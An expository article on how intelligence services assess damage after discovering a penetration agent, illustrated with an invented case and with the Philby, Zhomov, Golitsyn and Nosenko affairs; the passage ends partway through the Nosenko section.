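# Intelligence damage assessments after the discovery of a double agent

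## What a damage assessment has to find out

A damage assessment is an intelligence service's review after it discovers that one of its own officers or sources has been working for another country. The reviewers try to find out which secrets the other side obtained, and which of the service's own sources, reports and conclusions it can still believe. NCSC's *Damage Assessments*, a notice from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, gives the official American purpose as evaluating "actual or potential damage to national security" from the exposure of classified information. That covers leaks to newspapers as well as spying. Espionage adds a difficulty that leaks usually don't, because the other side can use what it has learned to send misleading information back through people the betrayed service still trusts.

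Four spies appear repeatedly in the public record of damage assessments. Kim Philby, a senior officer of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), agreed to work for Soviet intelligence in 1934, came under suspicion in 1951 and fled to Moscow in 1963. Aldrich Ames, an officer of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until the FBI arrested him in 1994. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked against Soviet espionage, sold secrets to Moscow, with interruptions, from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. Ana Montes, the senior Cuba analyst at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, worked for Cuban intelligence from the mid-1980s until the FBI arrested her in 2001.

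### From a source's report to a customer's decision

A human source is someone with access to secrets who passes them to a case officer, the member of the service who recruits and meets him. After a meeting, the case officer writes down what the source told him. Another officer edits the text, replaces whatever might identify the source with a short description, such as "an official with direct access who has reported reliably", and sends it out as a raw report.

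Analysts then compare the report with intercepted messages, satellite photographs, embassy cables and the foreign press. They usually do not know the source's name. Reagan's *Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals* (2014), a glossary for US Defense Department staff, defines their first task, evaluation, as judging an item's "credibility, reliability, pertinence, and accuracy". Afterwards they write finished intelligence, a judgement based on many raw reports. An estimate is finished intelligence about what another country will be able to do or intends to do. Finished intelligence goes to a customer, the official or department that receives it and acts on it.

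Some reports reach policymakers without going through analysts. *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020) recounts that in the early 1980s White House staff were reading clandestine reports that were often labeled "unevaluated intelligence". The staff noticed that these reports and Soviet propaganda both portrayed a more benign Soviet Union, and some staff began to doubt the CIA's reporting altogether.

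A minimal invented example shows the chain. Marsh works at the headquarters of an intelligence service and has read the files of three sources in a neighbouring country. In 2014 a clerk in that country's finance ministry reports that the government has paid for forty missiles. In 2017 an engineer at the factory reports that the missile flies 900 kilometres. In 2018 a colonel on the general staff reports that no unit will have it before 2022. At the end of 2018 analysts combine these claims in an estimate. The defence minister reads it and puts off the purchase of an air-defence system by two years. In 2020 the service discovers that Marsh has been working for the neighbouring country since 2015.

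To trace the harm from Marsh to the minister, assessors have to combine records kept by different people. The operations staff know who the three sources are. The analysts know which reports went into the estimate, if they kept good notes. The minister's staff know what he decided, though perhaps not which sentence in which paper persuaded him.

### Penetration agents, double agents and controlled sources

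The press calls all four spies named above double agents. Intelligence officers use the term more narrowly, and Reagan's glossary quotes William R. Johnson, a former CIA officer, complaining that no term is "more misused by amateurs and greenhorns". Philby, Ames, Hanssen and Montes were penetration agents, or moles, as is Marsh. A mole is an officer of one service who secretly works for another.

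A double agent in the strict sense is a source whom one service believes to be its own but whom the other side runs. Begoum's *Observations on the Double Agent*, a 1962 article in the CIA's internal journal, defined him as a person who does clandestine work for two services and withholds significant information from one on the other's instructions, though in very rare cases he does so without knowing it. A double agent deals with the target service from outside, as a source, whereas a penetration agent is normally on its staff.

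A penetration agent carries secrets out, while a double agent brings in material that may be false. A double agent can also protect a penetration agent, as the KGB, the Soviet security service, showed in the late 1980s. Orleans, in CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2025), reconstructs the case from published accounts, some of which contradict each other. In June 1985 Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, gave the KGB the identities of more than a dozen Soviet citizens who were secretly working for the United States. The losses that followed were bound to make the CIA look for a traitor, so the KGB set out to supply other explanations. In May 1987 one of its officers, Aleksandr Zhomov, approached the CIA's chief in Moscow on an overnight train and offered to spy. The CIA accepted him and ran him as a source for three years.

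Zhomov was a controlled source, meaning one whose reporting the opposing service decides. He was a plant from the beginning, but a controlled source may also start out honest and later be caught and made to choose between prison and cooperation. Begoum warned against thinking of control as all or nothing. He defined it as the capacity to start, alter or stop an agent's behaviour through physical or psychological leverage, and he thought complete physical control was rare outside wartime. Even a captured agent sometimes keeps a little freedom. In the Second World War, a number of Soviet, British and German agents managed to signal to their own side that they were under duress. A fabricator, who invents information for money or influence, is a different problem because no service directs him.

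Feed material is the information a service passes through a controlled source. Reagan's glossary describes it as "usually true but unimportant". The receiving service checks what it gets against its other evidence and soon stops trusting a source who is often wrong. The side in control therefore sends accurate material first, to build the source's credibility, and saves the falsehood for when it will matter. Bruce's definition of deception also includes "true but tailored information", facts chosen so that the reader draws the wrong conclusion.

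Zhomov's reporting fits this pattern closely. He warned the CIA that the KGB was about to send it a series of false volunteers, and volunteers who matched his descriptions appeared over several months from July 1987. He also gave the CIA a complete and accurate list of the sources whom the KGB had arrested in 1985 and 1986, with what had happened to each. Only his explanation was false. He attributed the arrests to brilliant KGB surveillance and careless American methods, when in fact Ames had sold the names. A CIA officer who checked Zhomov's facts would have found nearly all of them correct without getting any closer to identifying Ames.

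Passing true information through a double agent is risky for the sender, which somewhat limits the method. Orleans describes KGB officers who hesitated to release even worthless documents, for fear that a superior would later decide the material had been too sensitive and punish them. A secret that plainly hurt the other side is therefore better evidence that a source is genuine than many harmless facts. It is still not proof, since Begoum thought the Soviets were willing to sacrifice valuable information to establish an important double agent.

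### The three questions

After a double agent is exposed, reviewers have to find out what the agent gave away, which sources the other side then removed or controlled, and which reports and conclusions changed as a result.

Assessors usually begin with the files the agent opened, the meetings he attended and the colleagues who talked to him, which set an upper limit on what he could have given away. He will have passed on only some of this, and the evidence for how much is often his own word. In the example, the file registry shows that Marsh read all three sources' files. He admits that he named the clerk and the colonel in 2015, but says he cannot remember whether he named the engineer. A cautious reviewer will count the engineer as betrayed until there is evidence otherwise.

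A damage assessment has to find out which collection methods a spy revealed, as well as which names. Bruce describes the Integrated Damage Assessment, a joint study of several spy cases by analysts from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency in 1982 and 1983. The spies had revealed how American satellites collected photographs and signals. A government that knows what a satellite can see can hide things from it or build decoys for it to photograph, so it can pass false information through a satellite as well as through a human source.

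Working out what happened to the betrayed sources is harder when they have not been arrested. The neighbouring country arrests the clerk in 2016, so her fate is clear. The colonel is still free and reporting three years after Marsh gave his name, which suggests that the other side has taken control of him. But it may instead have left him alone for a time because a wave of arrests would have pointed to Marsh. The engineer's continued reporting is even more ambiguous, since nobody knows whether Marsh named him. The reviewers have to re-examine each man's bona fides, the evidence that he is what he claims to be, and they often cannot reach a clear answer. In Zhomov's case, five people at CIA headquarters knew the secret. By April 1990, according to Orleans, they were taking a straw poll after every exchange with him, and a majority called him genuine only about half the time. The question was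 settled when he did not take up an offer to smuggle him out of the Soviet Union that July.

The assessment must also find out which reports are still reliable, and their dates often help. The clerk's 2014 report came before Marsh's treason, so his exposure gives no reason to doubt the forty missiles. The colonel's 2018 report is a tainted report, one from a source known or suspected to be under control. It may contain nine correct statements about the names of commanders and the dates of exercises, but confirming them does not confirm a tenth, that no unit will have the missile before 2022. The taint does not prove the tenth statement false, but the estimate has lost its only evidence for the date, so the analysts no longer know when units will have the missile. If a radar has tracked a test flight over 900 kilometres, they can keep the engineer's figure without deciding whose side he is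 on. But if they believed him partly because the colonel had mentioned the same range, they must also lower their confidence in him.

The minister is last in the chain. The service can send him a recall notice to tell him it no longer trusts an earlier report, but he has already gone two years without the air-defence system. No file in the service will show whether the colonel's date changed his mind or only gave him a convenient reason for a saving he wanted anyway.

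False reporting can also lead a service to reject true information. In 1989, by Orleans's account, some of Zhomov's information apparently led the CIA to discard the reporting of Sergey Fedorenko, a genuine Russian volunteer, as possibly under KGB control. A review that looks only for lies the service believed will miss such errors.

The question about conclusions tends to get less attention than the others partly because answering it can expose an agency's own mistakes. In Bruce's example, American intelligence had reported a fire at a chemical weapons plant at Rabta in Libya. In March 1990 an analyst found that the Libyans had staged the fire, with painted burn marks on the walls and burning tyres for smoke, and that the plant was working normally. Publishing the correction was controversial because it exposed the earlier mistake, and Bruce observes that such work is unpopular with the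 managers whose reports it overturns. Even the current American directive, *Damage Assessments*, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, does not explicitly require a list of the reports already sent to customers, although it does require an estimate of the harm to sources and methods.

### The spy hunt, the trial and the inquiry into blame

People outside the services often confuse a damage assessment with three related kinds of work. The first is the hunt for the spy, which comes before the assessment. Investigators start from the losses and look for someone who knew about all of them, whereas assessors start from a person and work out what he knew. When the clerk disappears in 2016, the investigators list everyone who had read her file, and Marsh is one of perhaps a dozen names.

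The hunters' interests then conflict with the assessors'. Once the hunters suspect Marsh, they may want to leave him at his desk, to gather evidence or to use him. Reagan's glossary quotes a US Army manual under which the first priority in any such investigation is "to assess for possible exploitation". While he stays there, the service can hardly warn the minister about the colonel's report, or ask the analysts which papers relied on it, without risking that Marsh will hear of it.

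An assessment has to find out much more than a prosecution does. A court can convict on a few acts, and prosecutors prefer to prove those acts with documents the government is willing to make public. The assessors want the whole story, and their best witness is the accused, whose lawyer will tell him to keep quiet until there is an agreement on the sentence. After that he has reason to talk, but also reason to tell the assessors what they want to hear. Papers that the assessors would like to circulate among several departments may also be evidence that prosecutors need to keep intact. ODNI requires that American agencies' assessments not "unduly interfere with ongoing criminal investigations or prosecutions". The Department of Defense has likewise placed its damage review last, after a security review and a classification review.

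An inspector general, a parliamentary committee or an outside panel may conduct the inquiry into blame, which examines who should have noticed the spy. It depends on the same colleagues and supervisors whose memories the damage assessors need. A supervisor who recalls that Marsh used to borrow files he had no reason to see gives the assessors a valuable lead, but he also admits that he let it pass. Separating the two inquiries would make it easier for him to speak, but the American rules do not separate them completely, because ODNI requires a damage assessment to identify the weaknesses in security and personnel management that helped the spy.

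All this takes time, and customers may keep relying on the estimate until the work is finished. ODNI allows agencies to do a smaller exercise, the equity review, which lists what the other side may have learned, where the information came from and whose operations it affects, without analysis or recommendations. For Marsh, it would name the clerk, the engineer and the colonel and list the departments with a stake in them, but it would not help the minister decide whether to believe the date of 2022.

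## Kim Philby: reassessment without a confession, 1951 to 1963 and after

MI6 had reason to doubt Kim Philby from the summer of 1951, but he admitted nothing until January 1963. In between, British officers disagreed about whether he was a spy, so they could not settle which of the operations he had known about were still secure.

Philby joined MI6 in 1940 and spent much of the war working against German spies in Spain and Portugal. In 1944 he took charge of a new section that worked against Soviet intelligence. He ran the MI6 station in Istanbul from 1947, and in October 1949 he moved to Washington as MI6's liaison with the CIA and FBI. If he had worked for Moscow throughout, the Soviets could have learned of most British operations against them since 1944, and of some American ones.

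### The evidence of 1951

On 25 May 1951 two British diplomats, Donald Maclean and Guy Burgess, fled to the Soviet Union. MI5, the British security service, had been searching since 1949 for whoever had passed British secrets to Moscow some years earlier, and had concluded in April 1951 that it was Maclean. Philby knew about the search through his post in Washington. Burgess had been his friend since Cambridge and had lodged in his house from August 1950 to April 1951. MI5 suspected that Philby had used Burgess to warn Maclean.

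Philby tried to turn attention to Burgess. In a memorandum to London of 4 June, he claimed to have thought again about his old friend and wrote that Burgess had owned a camera and a sunlamp, worked late at home, made frequent trips to New York and left behind a book by Stalin. Burgess did make the trips, but AOL's *Files reveal spy Kim Philby's desperate bid to avoid exposure* (2015) points out that he was carrying messages to Philby's own KGB contact.

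MI5 had a dossier on Philby by the end of May. The most detailed account of it is Coldspur's *Kim Philby in 1951*, an article on a history blog whose author works closely from the released files and is harshly critical of the officers who wrote them. The dossier covered Philby's communism at Cambridge, his marriage to an Austrian communist, Litzi Friedmann, and the failed 1945 defection of a Soviet officer named Volkov. It also included a remark by Walter Krivitsky, a Soviet defector whom MI5 had questioned in 1940, about a Soviet agent who had worked as a journalist in the Spanish Civil War. Philby had reported on that war for *The Times*.

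Coldspur argues that the Americans took their conclusion from MI5's dossier. An MI5 officer, Arthur Martin, took a seven-point summary of it to Washington and gave it to Robert Lamphere of the FBI, who passed it to William Harvey of the CIA. Harvey presented its conclusions as his own. The CIA then gave his report to the visiting head of MI5, Percy Sillitoe, who took the allegations back to London without knowing that they had come from his own service. Older histories credit Harvey with working the case out himself. If Coldspur is right, the agreement between the two services added very little to the evidence. Harvey's main addition was to suggest that Philby might be "ELLI", a Soviet spy in British intelligence whom the defector Igor Gouzenko had described.

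The CIA was also divided. James Angleton, an officer who lunched regularly with Philby, wrote a memorandum that treated Philby as Burgess's dupe. But the CIA's director, Walter Bedell Smith, told MI6 that Philby could not return to Washington, and by one account he threatened to end the intelligence relationship unless MI6 dismissed him. The MI6 chief, Stewart Menzies, asked Philby to resign. The date of the resignation is uncertain. A Foreign Office memorandum gives June, ministers later told Parliament it was July, and another record gives 18 September.

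Dick White, MI5's head of counter-espionage, interviewed Philby three times between 12 and 16 June. Coldspur's *Special Bulletin*, a close reading of the transcripts, describes ringing telephones, leading questions and an interviewer who did not know his papers well. White told Philby that he would eventually need to make a statement both of them could use with the CIA and FBI. White concluded that Philby was lying, but cabled Washington that Philby had answered "with frankness".

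In July James Easton, Menzies's deputy at MI6, told the CIA and FBI that Philby was guilty only of indiscretion. Easton recalled in 1986 that when he came home, he discovered that Menzies had kept part of the dossier from him. He then confronted Philby and decided that Philby was probably guilty. John Sinclair, who would succeed Menzies as chief, continued to believe Philby was innocent.

White submitted his full report on 30 November, and a week later Winston Churchill, newly returned as prime minister, ordered an immediate interrogation. Helenus Milmo, a barrister who had served in MI5, questioned Philby on 12 December. According to The National Archives' *Confessions from the Cambridge Five*, a guide to the MI5 files released in January 2025, the transcript runs to 89 pages and shows that Philby often had no answer. Milmo pressed him on Litzi's many trips around Europe in the 1930s, which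 MI5 took as a sign that she had been a courier. Milmo reported that Philby was guilty. Within ten days MI6 officers were contesting his findings.

### What could not follow from a suspicion

Milmo had no confession and no document that Philby had passed to Moscow. MI5 had traced Maclean through Venona, an American project to decipher Soviet telegrams of the 1940s, and using the decrypts in court would have revealed which telegrams the Americans could read. But Philby had known about Venona since 1949, so if he was a spy, Moscow already knew about it. Some of the people trying to judge his case had still not been told. Coldspur quotes an August 1951 diary entry by Guy Liddell, MI5's deputy head, who was still arranging for Bedell Smith to learn where the evidence against Maclean came from.

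The questions were also too narrow for a damage assessment. White and Milmo concentrated on who had warned Maclean at the last minute. Moscow had known of the danger for weeks, according to Coldspur, and London had already put off Maclean's interrogation until 18 June, so nobody needed to send a last-minute warning. If that is right, Philby's questioners spent much of their time on something he had not done. They spent much less on the sources and plans he might have given away since 1940. When the Americans pressed in August for an interrogation about Volkov and Gouzenko, Liddell replied that MI5 was still gathering information.

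The accusation against Philby was also a poor basis for warning others, because his own service disputed it. MI6 would have had to tell its officers, its allies and the exiles it was training that plans known to Philby were unsafe, while some of its senior staff maintained that he was innocent. None of the three services has published a damage assessment of Philby from 1951. The joint operations he had helped to coordinate continued after he left Washington, some of them for years.

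### The clearance of November 1955

Marcus Lipton, a Labour MP, named Philby in the House of Commons on 25 October 1955, asking whether the prime minister meant to cover up his "dubious third man activities" (Hansard, *Burgess and Maclean*). The third man was whoever had warned the diplomats Burgess and Maclean. The government's report on the case, published that September, had been cautious about whether they were warned, finding too little evidence "to form a definite conclusion or to warrant prosecution" (quoted in Coldspur, *Third and Fourth Men*).

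The foreign secretary, Harold Macmillan, went further on 7 November. He told MPs that investigators had found no evidence that Philby had warned anyone, and that he had "no reason to conclude" that Philby had ever betrayed the country (Hansard, 1955). He acknowledged Philby's communist associates and said that inquiries into a possible tip-off were continuing, but he did not mention Milmo's finding of guilt from almost four years earlier.

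Macmillan defended the need for proof by warning that acting against employees on suspicion may begin with good motives but soon degenerates into personal vendettas or tyranny. He also reminded the House that English law gave the government no power to stop a man leaving the country unless it was ready to charge him. These were good reasons not to punish Philby, but they did not show that MI6 should have gone on trusting operations he had known about, since it could abandon a landing site without proving who had betrayed it. Abandoning enough of these operations, however, would have shown both friends and enemies what MI6 believed about him.

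Philby called a press conference the next day. According to a newsreel transcript kept by Learning on Screen, he said that he was satisfied with the clearance and was not the third man. Lipton withdrew his allegation on 10 November. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, had tried to unmask Philby in 1955, according to Papers Past's *Hoover 'told British Philby was spy'*, a 1977 press report based on FBI files.

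In 1956 Philby moved to Beirut as correspondent for *The Observer* and *The Economist*. MI6 began taking reports from him again, using him as a source on the Middle East, although MI5 believed he was a Soviet agent and the question of his bona fides remained unresolved. Edward Heath, then a Foreign Office minister, later assured MPs that Philby had seen no official information since 1951, but this assurance did not cover the information Philby was giving MI6.

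### The statement of January 1963

In 1962 Flora Solomon, an old friend of Philby's, told MI5 that he had tried to recruit her in the 1930s. MI6 sent Nicholas Elliott, who had defended Philby for years, to Beirut to offer him immunity in return for a full account. According to the Morning Star's *Cambridge spy Kim Philby declared he would have done it all again*, MI6 secretly recorded their conversations.

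Philby handed over a typed statement on 11 January 1963. It was six pages long and incomplete, according to Reuters' *Secret UK files detailing confessions of Cambridge Five spies released* (2025), and covered only 1932 to 1940. He apologised for not finishing it and promised to pass Elliott the rest in the gentlemen's lavatory during a dinner that evening. In conversation he said he had worked for the Soviets from 1934 to 1946. He also admitted that he had told Moscow about Volkov, which The National Archives calls a "fleeting but significant admission". He disappeared on 23 January and later surfaced in Moscow.

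Most importantly, Philby held back everything after 1946 except his 1951 warning to Maclean. This left out his time in Istanbul and Washington and the joint operations with the Americans. He claimed to have stopped spying in 1946 but gave no meaningful reason. The warning also fitted badly with that claim, since it meant he had still been willing to betray an active MI5 investigation to protect a Soviet agent.

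The Independent, reporting on the released transcript, describes the confession as "littered with lies and evasions", including Philby's claim to have broken with Soviet intelligence in 1946. MI5 was more trusting at the time. In a letter of January 1963 that historians of the case have quoted, its head, Roger Hollis, told Hoover that Philby's statement was substantially true. Hollis wrote that MI5 had no evidence of spying after 1946 except for the warning to Maclean, so the harm to American interests was probably confined to the Second World War. This was in effect a damage assessment, and it rested largely on Philby's own word. If Hoover had accepted it, the Americans would have had no need to re-examine what they had told Philby in Washington.

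In July Heath repeated to MPs that Philby had worked for the Soviets "before 1946", and said that he had warned Maclean through Burgess (Hansard, 1963). Heath did not think a more diligent inquiry in 1955 would have found the evidence. On 16 July Macmillan, now prime minister, asked the House to stop discussing the case, and the leader of the opposition agreed. The next day MPs formally resolved that events had justified Lipton's original allegation (Hansard, 1963).

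In *My Silent War*, the memoir he published from Moscow in 1968, Philby dropped his claim that he had stopped spying for the Soviets in 1946 and presented his Washington years as work for Soviet intelligence. The memoir is also propaganda, and Philby enjoyed embarrassing his old colleagues. In Britain, officers who believed that someone had warned him in 1962 began a hunt for other moles that lasted years. No one ever questioned Philby as a prisoner with a reason to cooperate, as American assessors later questioned Robert Hanssen.

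### Volkov

The case that can most confidently be blamed on Philby began in the summer of 1945. Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet intelligence officer serving as vice-consul in Istanbul, offered to defect and name Soviet agents in London, including one he said was in British counter-intelligence. He asked the British to keep the matter out of their telegrams, which he believed Moscow could read, so the offer went to London by diplomatic bag. Menzies gave it to Philby, who headed the anti-Soviet section. Philby told his Soviet contact, arranged to handle the matter in person and delayed his journey to Istanbul. By the time he arrived, about three weeks after the approach, Soviet officers had taken Volkov and his wife to Moscow.

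Philby's admission in 1963 is strong evidence because it made his position worse. The timing also supports it. Christopher Andrew, MI5's authorised historian, has pointed out that two Soviet officers posing as diplomatic couriers obtained Turkish visas within days of the case reaching Philby.

MI6 heard other possible explanations from Philby, who wrote the report on the failure. He blamed the delay on Volkov's insistence on using the diplomatic bag, but the delay only gave the Soviets time to act and does not explain how they knew. He also suggested that the Soviets might have noticed Volkov's nervousness or listened to his conversations, and both suggestions were reasonable. In 1951 the Volkov case was on MI5's list of reasons to suspect Philby, and Liddell, who listened to the first interviews, found Philby's answers about it unconvincing. MI6 had no separate account of the loss to compare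 with the one written by the most likely culprit.

### Albania, the Baltic states and Ukraine

Many more people died in the operations that followed, and Philby's part in them is harder to establish. In October 1949 MI6 began landing Albanian exiles on their country's coast to start an uprising against the communist government of Enver Hoxha. The CIA joined in with parachute drops the following year. Nicholas Bethell's *The Great Betrayal* (1984) blamed the disaster chiefly on Philby. He had helped to coordinate the two services from Washington, so he knew the general plan, and Albanian troops often seemed to be expecting the men when they arrived.

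The dates weaken the theory that Philby's betrayal explains the failure of the CIA's drops into Albania, but they don't rule it out. Philby left Washington in June 1951. That July the CIA dropped a dozen men, and Albanian forces killed or captured them all. He may have reported the plan before he left, but he can hardly have supplied details for drops in 1952 and 1953. By then the Albanian security service had captured a team and forced its radio operator to send messages asking for more men, whom it caught on arrival. Hoxha credited this radio deception and said Philby deserved no thanks, though he had reason to favor his own police. Albert Lulushi's *Operation Valuable Fiend* (2014), which draws on declassified CIA records, also attributes the failures mainly to other causes. The planners recruited in refugee camps full of gossip and informers, and they overestimated how many Albanians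 would risk their families to help a stranger.

The Soviet deception in the Baltic states began before Philby went to Washington. Tom Bower's *The Red Web* (1989) traces it to late 1945, when a boat carrying Latvian agents from Sweden capsized and the Soviet security police captured the men and their codes. A Soviet officer in Riga, Janis Lukasevics, then used captured radio operators to persuade MI6 that a resistance network was waiting for its help. From 1949 MI6 landed more agents from a fast former German naval boat, and the men who met them on the beach worked for Lukasevics. MI6 kept sending agents for several years after Philby's dismissal.

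Philby could have given Moscow valuable confirmation that the British believed the false network was real. He ran the anti-Soviet section in London when the deception started, and in Washington he took part in talks about the Baltic operations. But Lukasevics did not need Philby to tell him where the agents would land, because MI6 was sending that information to radio operators under Soviet control.

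Philby came closer to a direct admission about Ukraine. In *My Silent War* he wrote that in 1951 he had learned the names and landing points of three six-man groups that MI6 was about to drop, and that he could make an informed guess about what became of them. Even so, the Soviets had other ways to find out. Their security forces had been fighting the Ukrainian underground since 1944, had planted informers throughout it and killed its commander in March 1950. Myron Matviyeyko, a senior exile whom MI6 dropped by parachute in May 1951, fell into Soviet hands that June and then helped deceive his former colleagues by radio for years. The CIA, working with a rival group of exiles, suffered similar losses.

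From the late 1940s the CIA supported WiN, a Polish resistance organisation that the Polish security service had taken over and was running itself. Warsaw announced the deception in December 1952. The CIA could fall for the same method without a mole in Washington. This does not clear Philby, since several leaks can destroy one operation, but it does mean that MI6 could not tell from his exposure how much of each failure to blame on him. If MI6 blamed him for everything, it might overlook the informers and captured radios that would defeat its next operation.

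### Moscow's doubts about Philby

Soviet intelligence had reassessed Philby during the war and reached the wrong conclusion. By 1942 he, Burgess, Maclean, Anthony Blunt of MI5 and John Cairncross, a British official who later worked on codebreaking, were supplying Moscow with thousands of secret documents. Some officers in Moscow thought the material was too good to be true. The fullest account comes from Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who copied files by hand and brought his notes to Britain in 1992. He and Andrew published a history based on the notes in 1999.

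Elena Modrzhinskaya, who headed the British department in Moscow, suspected that all five Cambridge spies were double agents run by the British. She could not believe that British intelligence would give men with known communist pasts the posts they held. The officers who had recruited and run them were suspect too, because Stalin's police had shot some as traitors and another, Alexander Orlov, had fled to the West. The defector Walter Krivitsky had talked to the British, yet Philby joined MI6 soon afterwards.

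She was also suspicious because Philby and Blunt reported almost no MI6 agents inside the Soviet Union, and Moscow assumed that MI6 had some there. In fact there were none. Coldspur quotes Philby's recollection that Soviet intelligence was "invisible and inaudible" to MI6 at the end of the war. The truth therefore counted against Philby, and a false list of British spies might have made him look more reliable.

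In October 1943 Moscow told its London station that the Cambridge Five were under British control. It ordered its officers to keep meeting them as usual, so as not to alert the British, and to work out which of their documents were meant to mislead. Moscow also sent an eight-man surveillance team to follow the five and catch them meeting their supposed British controllers. According to Mitrokhin's notes, the men spoke no English and wore conspicuously Russian clothes. They found no such meetings, but this proved very little because they were so poorly suited to the job.

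Moscow began to trust Philby again in June 1944, when it compared recent MI6 documents from him with material from other sources and found that they largely agreed. It told its officers in London that it would have to revise its view of Philby and the whole group. The match was not conclusive, since the British could have deliberately supplied accurate documents. But it was better evidence than anything Modrzhinskaya had, because Philby could have failed the comparison, while she could explain almost any result by treating accurate documents as bait and missing ones as concealment.

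While the suspicion lasted, Moscow risked ignoring true reports from some of the best sources it ever had. Its caution continued after the war. When Philby fled to Moscow in 1963, the KGB kept him at a distance for years, and he did not visit its headquarters until 1977.

### Dates and open disputes

Philby came under direct suspicion in June 1951, and MI5's first review of him ended that December when Milmo concluded that he was guilty. Heath publicly exposed him in the Commons on 1 July 1963. The latest substantial addition to the evidence came on 14 January 2025, when the National Archives opened 21 MI5 files on him, including KV 2/4737, which contains his confession.

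These files are incomplete. Coldspur argues that MI5 kept at least one more file, because White's biographer described a thin one from 1939, containing Philby's own résumé, that is not among those released. MI6 does not release its case files, so historians cannot check what it concluded about the Albanian, Baltic and Ukrainian operations, or when.

Historians still disagree about how many of the men in those operations died because of Philby. They also disagree about whether anyone gave Maclean a last-minute warning, and whether Elliott left Beirut without securing Philby because he was careless or because MI6 preferred an escape to a trial.

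## Genuine or controlled: Nosenko, Cuba and East Germany, 1961 to 1990

During the Second World War, Soviet intelligence wrongly suspected its best British agents of being plants. The CIA made the same kind of mistake in the 1960s with Yuri Nosenko, a genuine KGB defector, and imprisoned him for more than three years. In Cuba and East Germany, however, it trusted agents who were working for the other side. After discovering a traitor, reviewers have to judge whether each source he could have named is genuine or controlled.

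### Golitsyn's prediction

Anatoly Golitsyn, a KGB officer, defected in Helsinki on 15 December 1961. He told the CIA that the KGB had spies inside Western governments, including the CIA itself, and was running an enormous deception programme to protect them. He also expected the KGB to send false defectors after him to discredit his claims. *The Defectors Nosenko and Golitsyn* (Waller, 1977), a memorandum by the CIA's inspector general, summed up this thesis as the view that Soviet defectors could not be trusted, although Golitsyn's supporters in the CIA made an exception for him.

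His prediction was very hard to refute, because a later defector who contradicted him could be explained as someone the KGB had sent to discredit him, and one who agreed with him as someone the KGB had given true information to build up the defector's credibility.

The fullest account of what followed is CIA's *The Monster Plot*, the report of a reinvestigation led by John Hart, a retired officer, in 1976 and 1977. The title is critics' nickname for Golitsyn's theory. Hart was scathing about the theory, but he explained why experienced officers believed it. The KGB had penetrated British intelligence through Philby and George Blake, an MI6 officer. In West Germany, its agent Heinz Felfe had become deputy head of counter-intelligence against the Soviets at the BND, the foreign intelligence service. Some CIA specialists thought the KGB had let Felfe catch real Soviet operations so that he would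 be promoted, and Hart found some substance in this. If the KGB would sacrifice its own operations to advance one agent, it might also do so to make a false defector believable.

James Angleton, who had lunched with Philby in Washington and now headed the CIA's Counterintelligence Staff, became the theory's most powerful supporter. His staff had no Russian speaker who could work on the case, so its officers talked to Golitsyn in English, which he did not speak fluently. Early in 1962 a CIA diagnosis described Golitsyn as a "paranoid personality". His handlers worried that this might interrupt the interviews, but did not treat it as a reason to doubt his theories. Many of his facts had proved correct, and they also trusted his generalisations. Most FBI agents were more careful, accepting what he knew at first hand but rejecting most of what he inferred from it.

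### Nosenko's reception

Nosenko approached the CIA in Geneva in June 1962, less than six months after Golitsyn defected. He belonged to the Second Chief Directorate, the part of the KGB that watched foreigners inside the Soviet Union, and was in Geneva as security officer to a delegation at disarmament talks. He said a woman had stolen 900 Swiss francs of official money from him, and offered two secrets for 2,000 francs. Both turned out to be true. On 11 June the two officers handling him cabled headquarters that he had conclusively proved his bona fides.

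The senior of the two, Tennent Bagley, then flew to Washington with the tapes. Angleton gave him ten to fifteen volumes of Golitsyn's interviews to read over a weekend, and by the end of it Bagley believed that the KGB had sent Nosenko. To get Golitsyn's opinion without naming the source, the CIA put some of Nosenko's information into an invented anonymous letter. Bagley told Golitsyn that he suspected a deception, possibly connected with Golitsyn's own defection, and Golitsyn agreed that the signs were serious. Their agreement was not independent confirmation, because Bagley had formed his opinion by reading Golitsyn's interviews, and Golitsyn had heard Bagley's opinion before giving his own.

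From then on Bagley and David Murphy, who became head of the CIA's Soviet division in 1963, counted almost everything against Nosenko. In 1962 he had reported a KGB agent in the British Admiralty, which helped the British to catch John Vassall. Golitsyn had already given a vaguer lead, so the division concluded that the KGB had given up a man it expected to lose anyway. This was a reasonable possibility, but the British counter-intelligence service said in 1976 that Nosenko's information had clinched the identification, and it could recall nothing in his British leads that looked like an attempt to mislead. Other inferences were much weaker. In January 1964, when Nosenko joked that a CIA officer standing behind a bar was "the barman", the officer feared that Nosenko knew his own former codename, AEBARMAN, and that a mole must have told him.

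Nosenko defected on 4 February 1964, saying that Moscow had ordered him home. He also said he had seen the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, who had lived in the Soviet Union before he shot President Kennedy the previous November, and that the KGB had not used Oswald. If Nosenko was a plant, his claim about Oswald was a very important lie. Murphy assured him that the CIA accepted him as genuine and brought him to the United States. Within days Richard Helms, who ran the CIA's clandestine operations, approved a plan based on the premise that the KGB had sent Nosenko and that the CIA must eventually "break" him.

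On 4 April a CIA examiner gave Nosenko a polygraph test. Murphy's division had instructed the examiner to tell Nosenko he had failed whatever the result. To frighten Nosenko, the examiner also attached a second instrument, which he said recorded brain waves. He reported that Nosenko was a Soviet agent. Officers building the case against Nosenko then cited the test as valid evidence without describing how it had been carried out. In 1966 three specialists from the CIA's Office of Security reviewed the charts. The senior one called the examiner's conclusion a gross misinterpretation and found that some of the supposed lies were answers known to be true.

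Guards took Nosenko straight from the test to an attic room, and in August 1965 they moved him to a windowless cell the CIA had built for him. Interrogators questioned him on at most 292 of his 1,277 days in confinement. On the other days he had almost nobody to talk to. In 1966 he said he was hearing voices, and later he lost about forty pounds on a hunger strike, but Bagley and a CIA psychiatrist thought he was faking the voices to improve his conditions. They would accept only a confession. When an interrogator gave him one to sign in 1965, Nosenko said he would sign if it served the United States and everyone understood that it was untrue, but they did not let him.

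### How the case against him was built

Hart's CIA study traced many of Nosenko's supposed lies to bad records. Bagley's Russian was too weak for the first interviews. His colleague spoke native Russian but showed off his own knowledge instead of listening, and he summarised Nosenko's answers inaccurately. He later dictated the "transcripts" straight into English, guided by Bagley's faulty notes. In March 1964 an earlier KGB defector compared the tapes with these transcripts and reported many omissions and distortions. The defector offered to list them all, but nobody seems to have asked him to.

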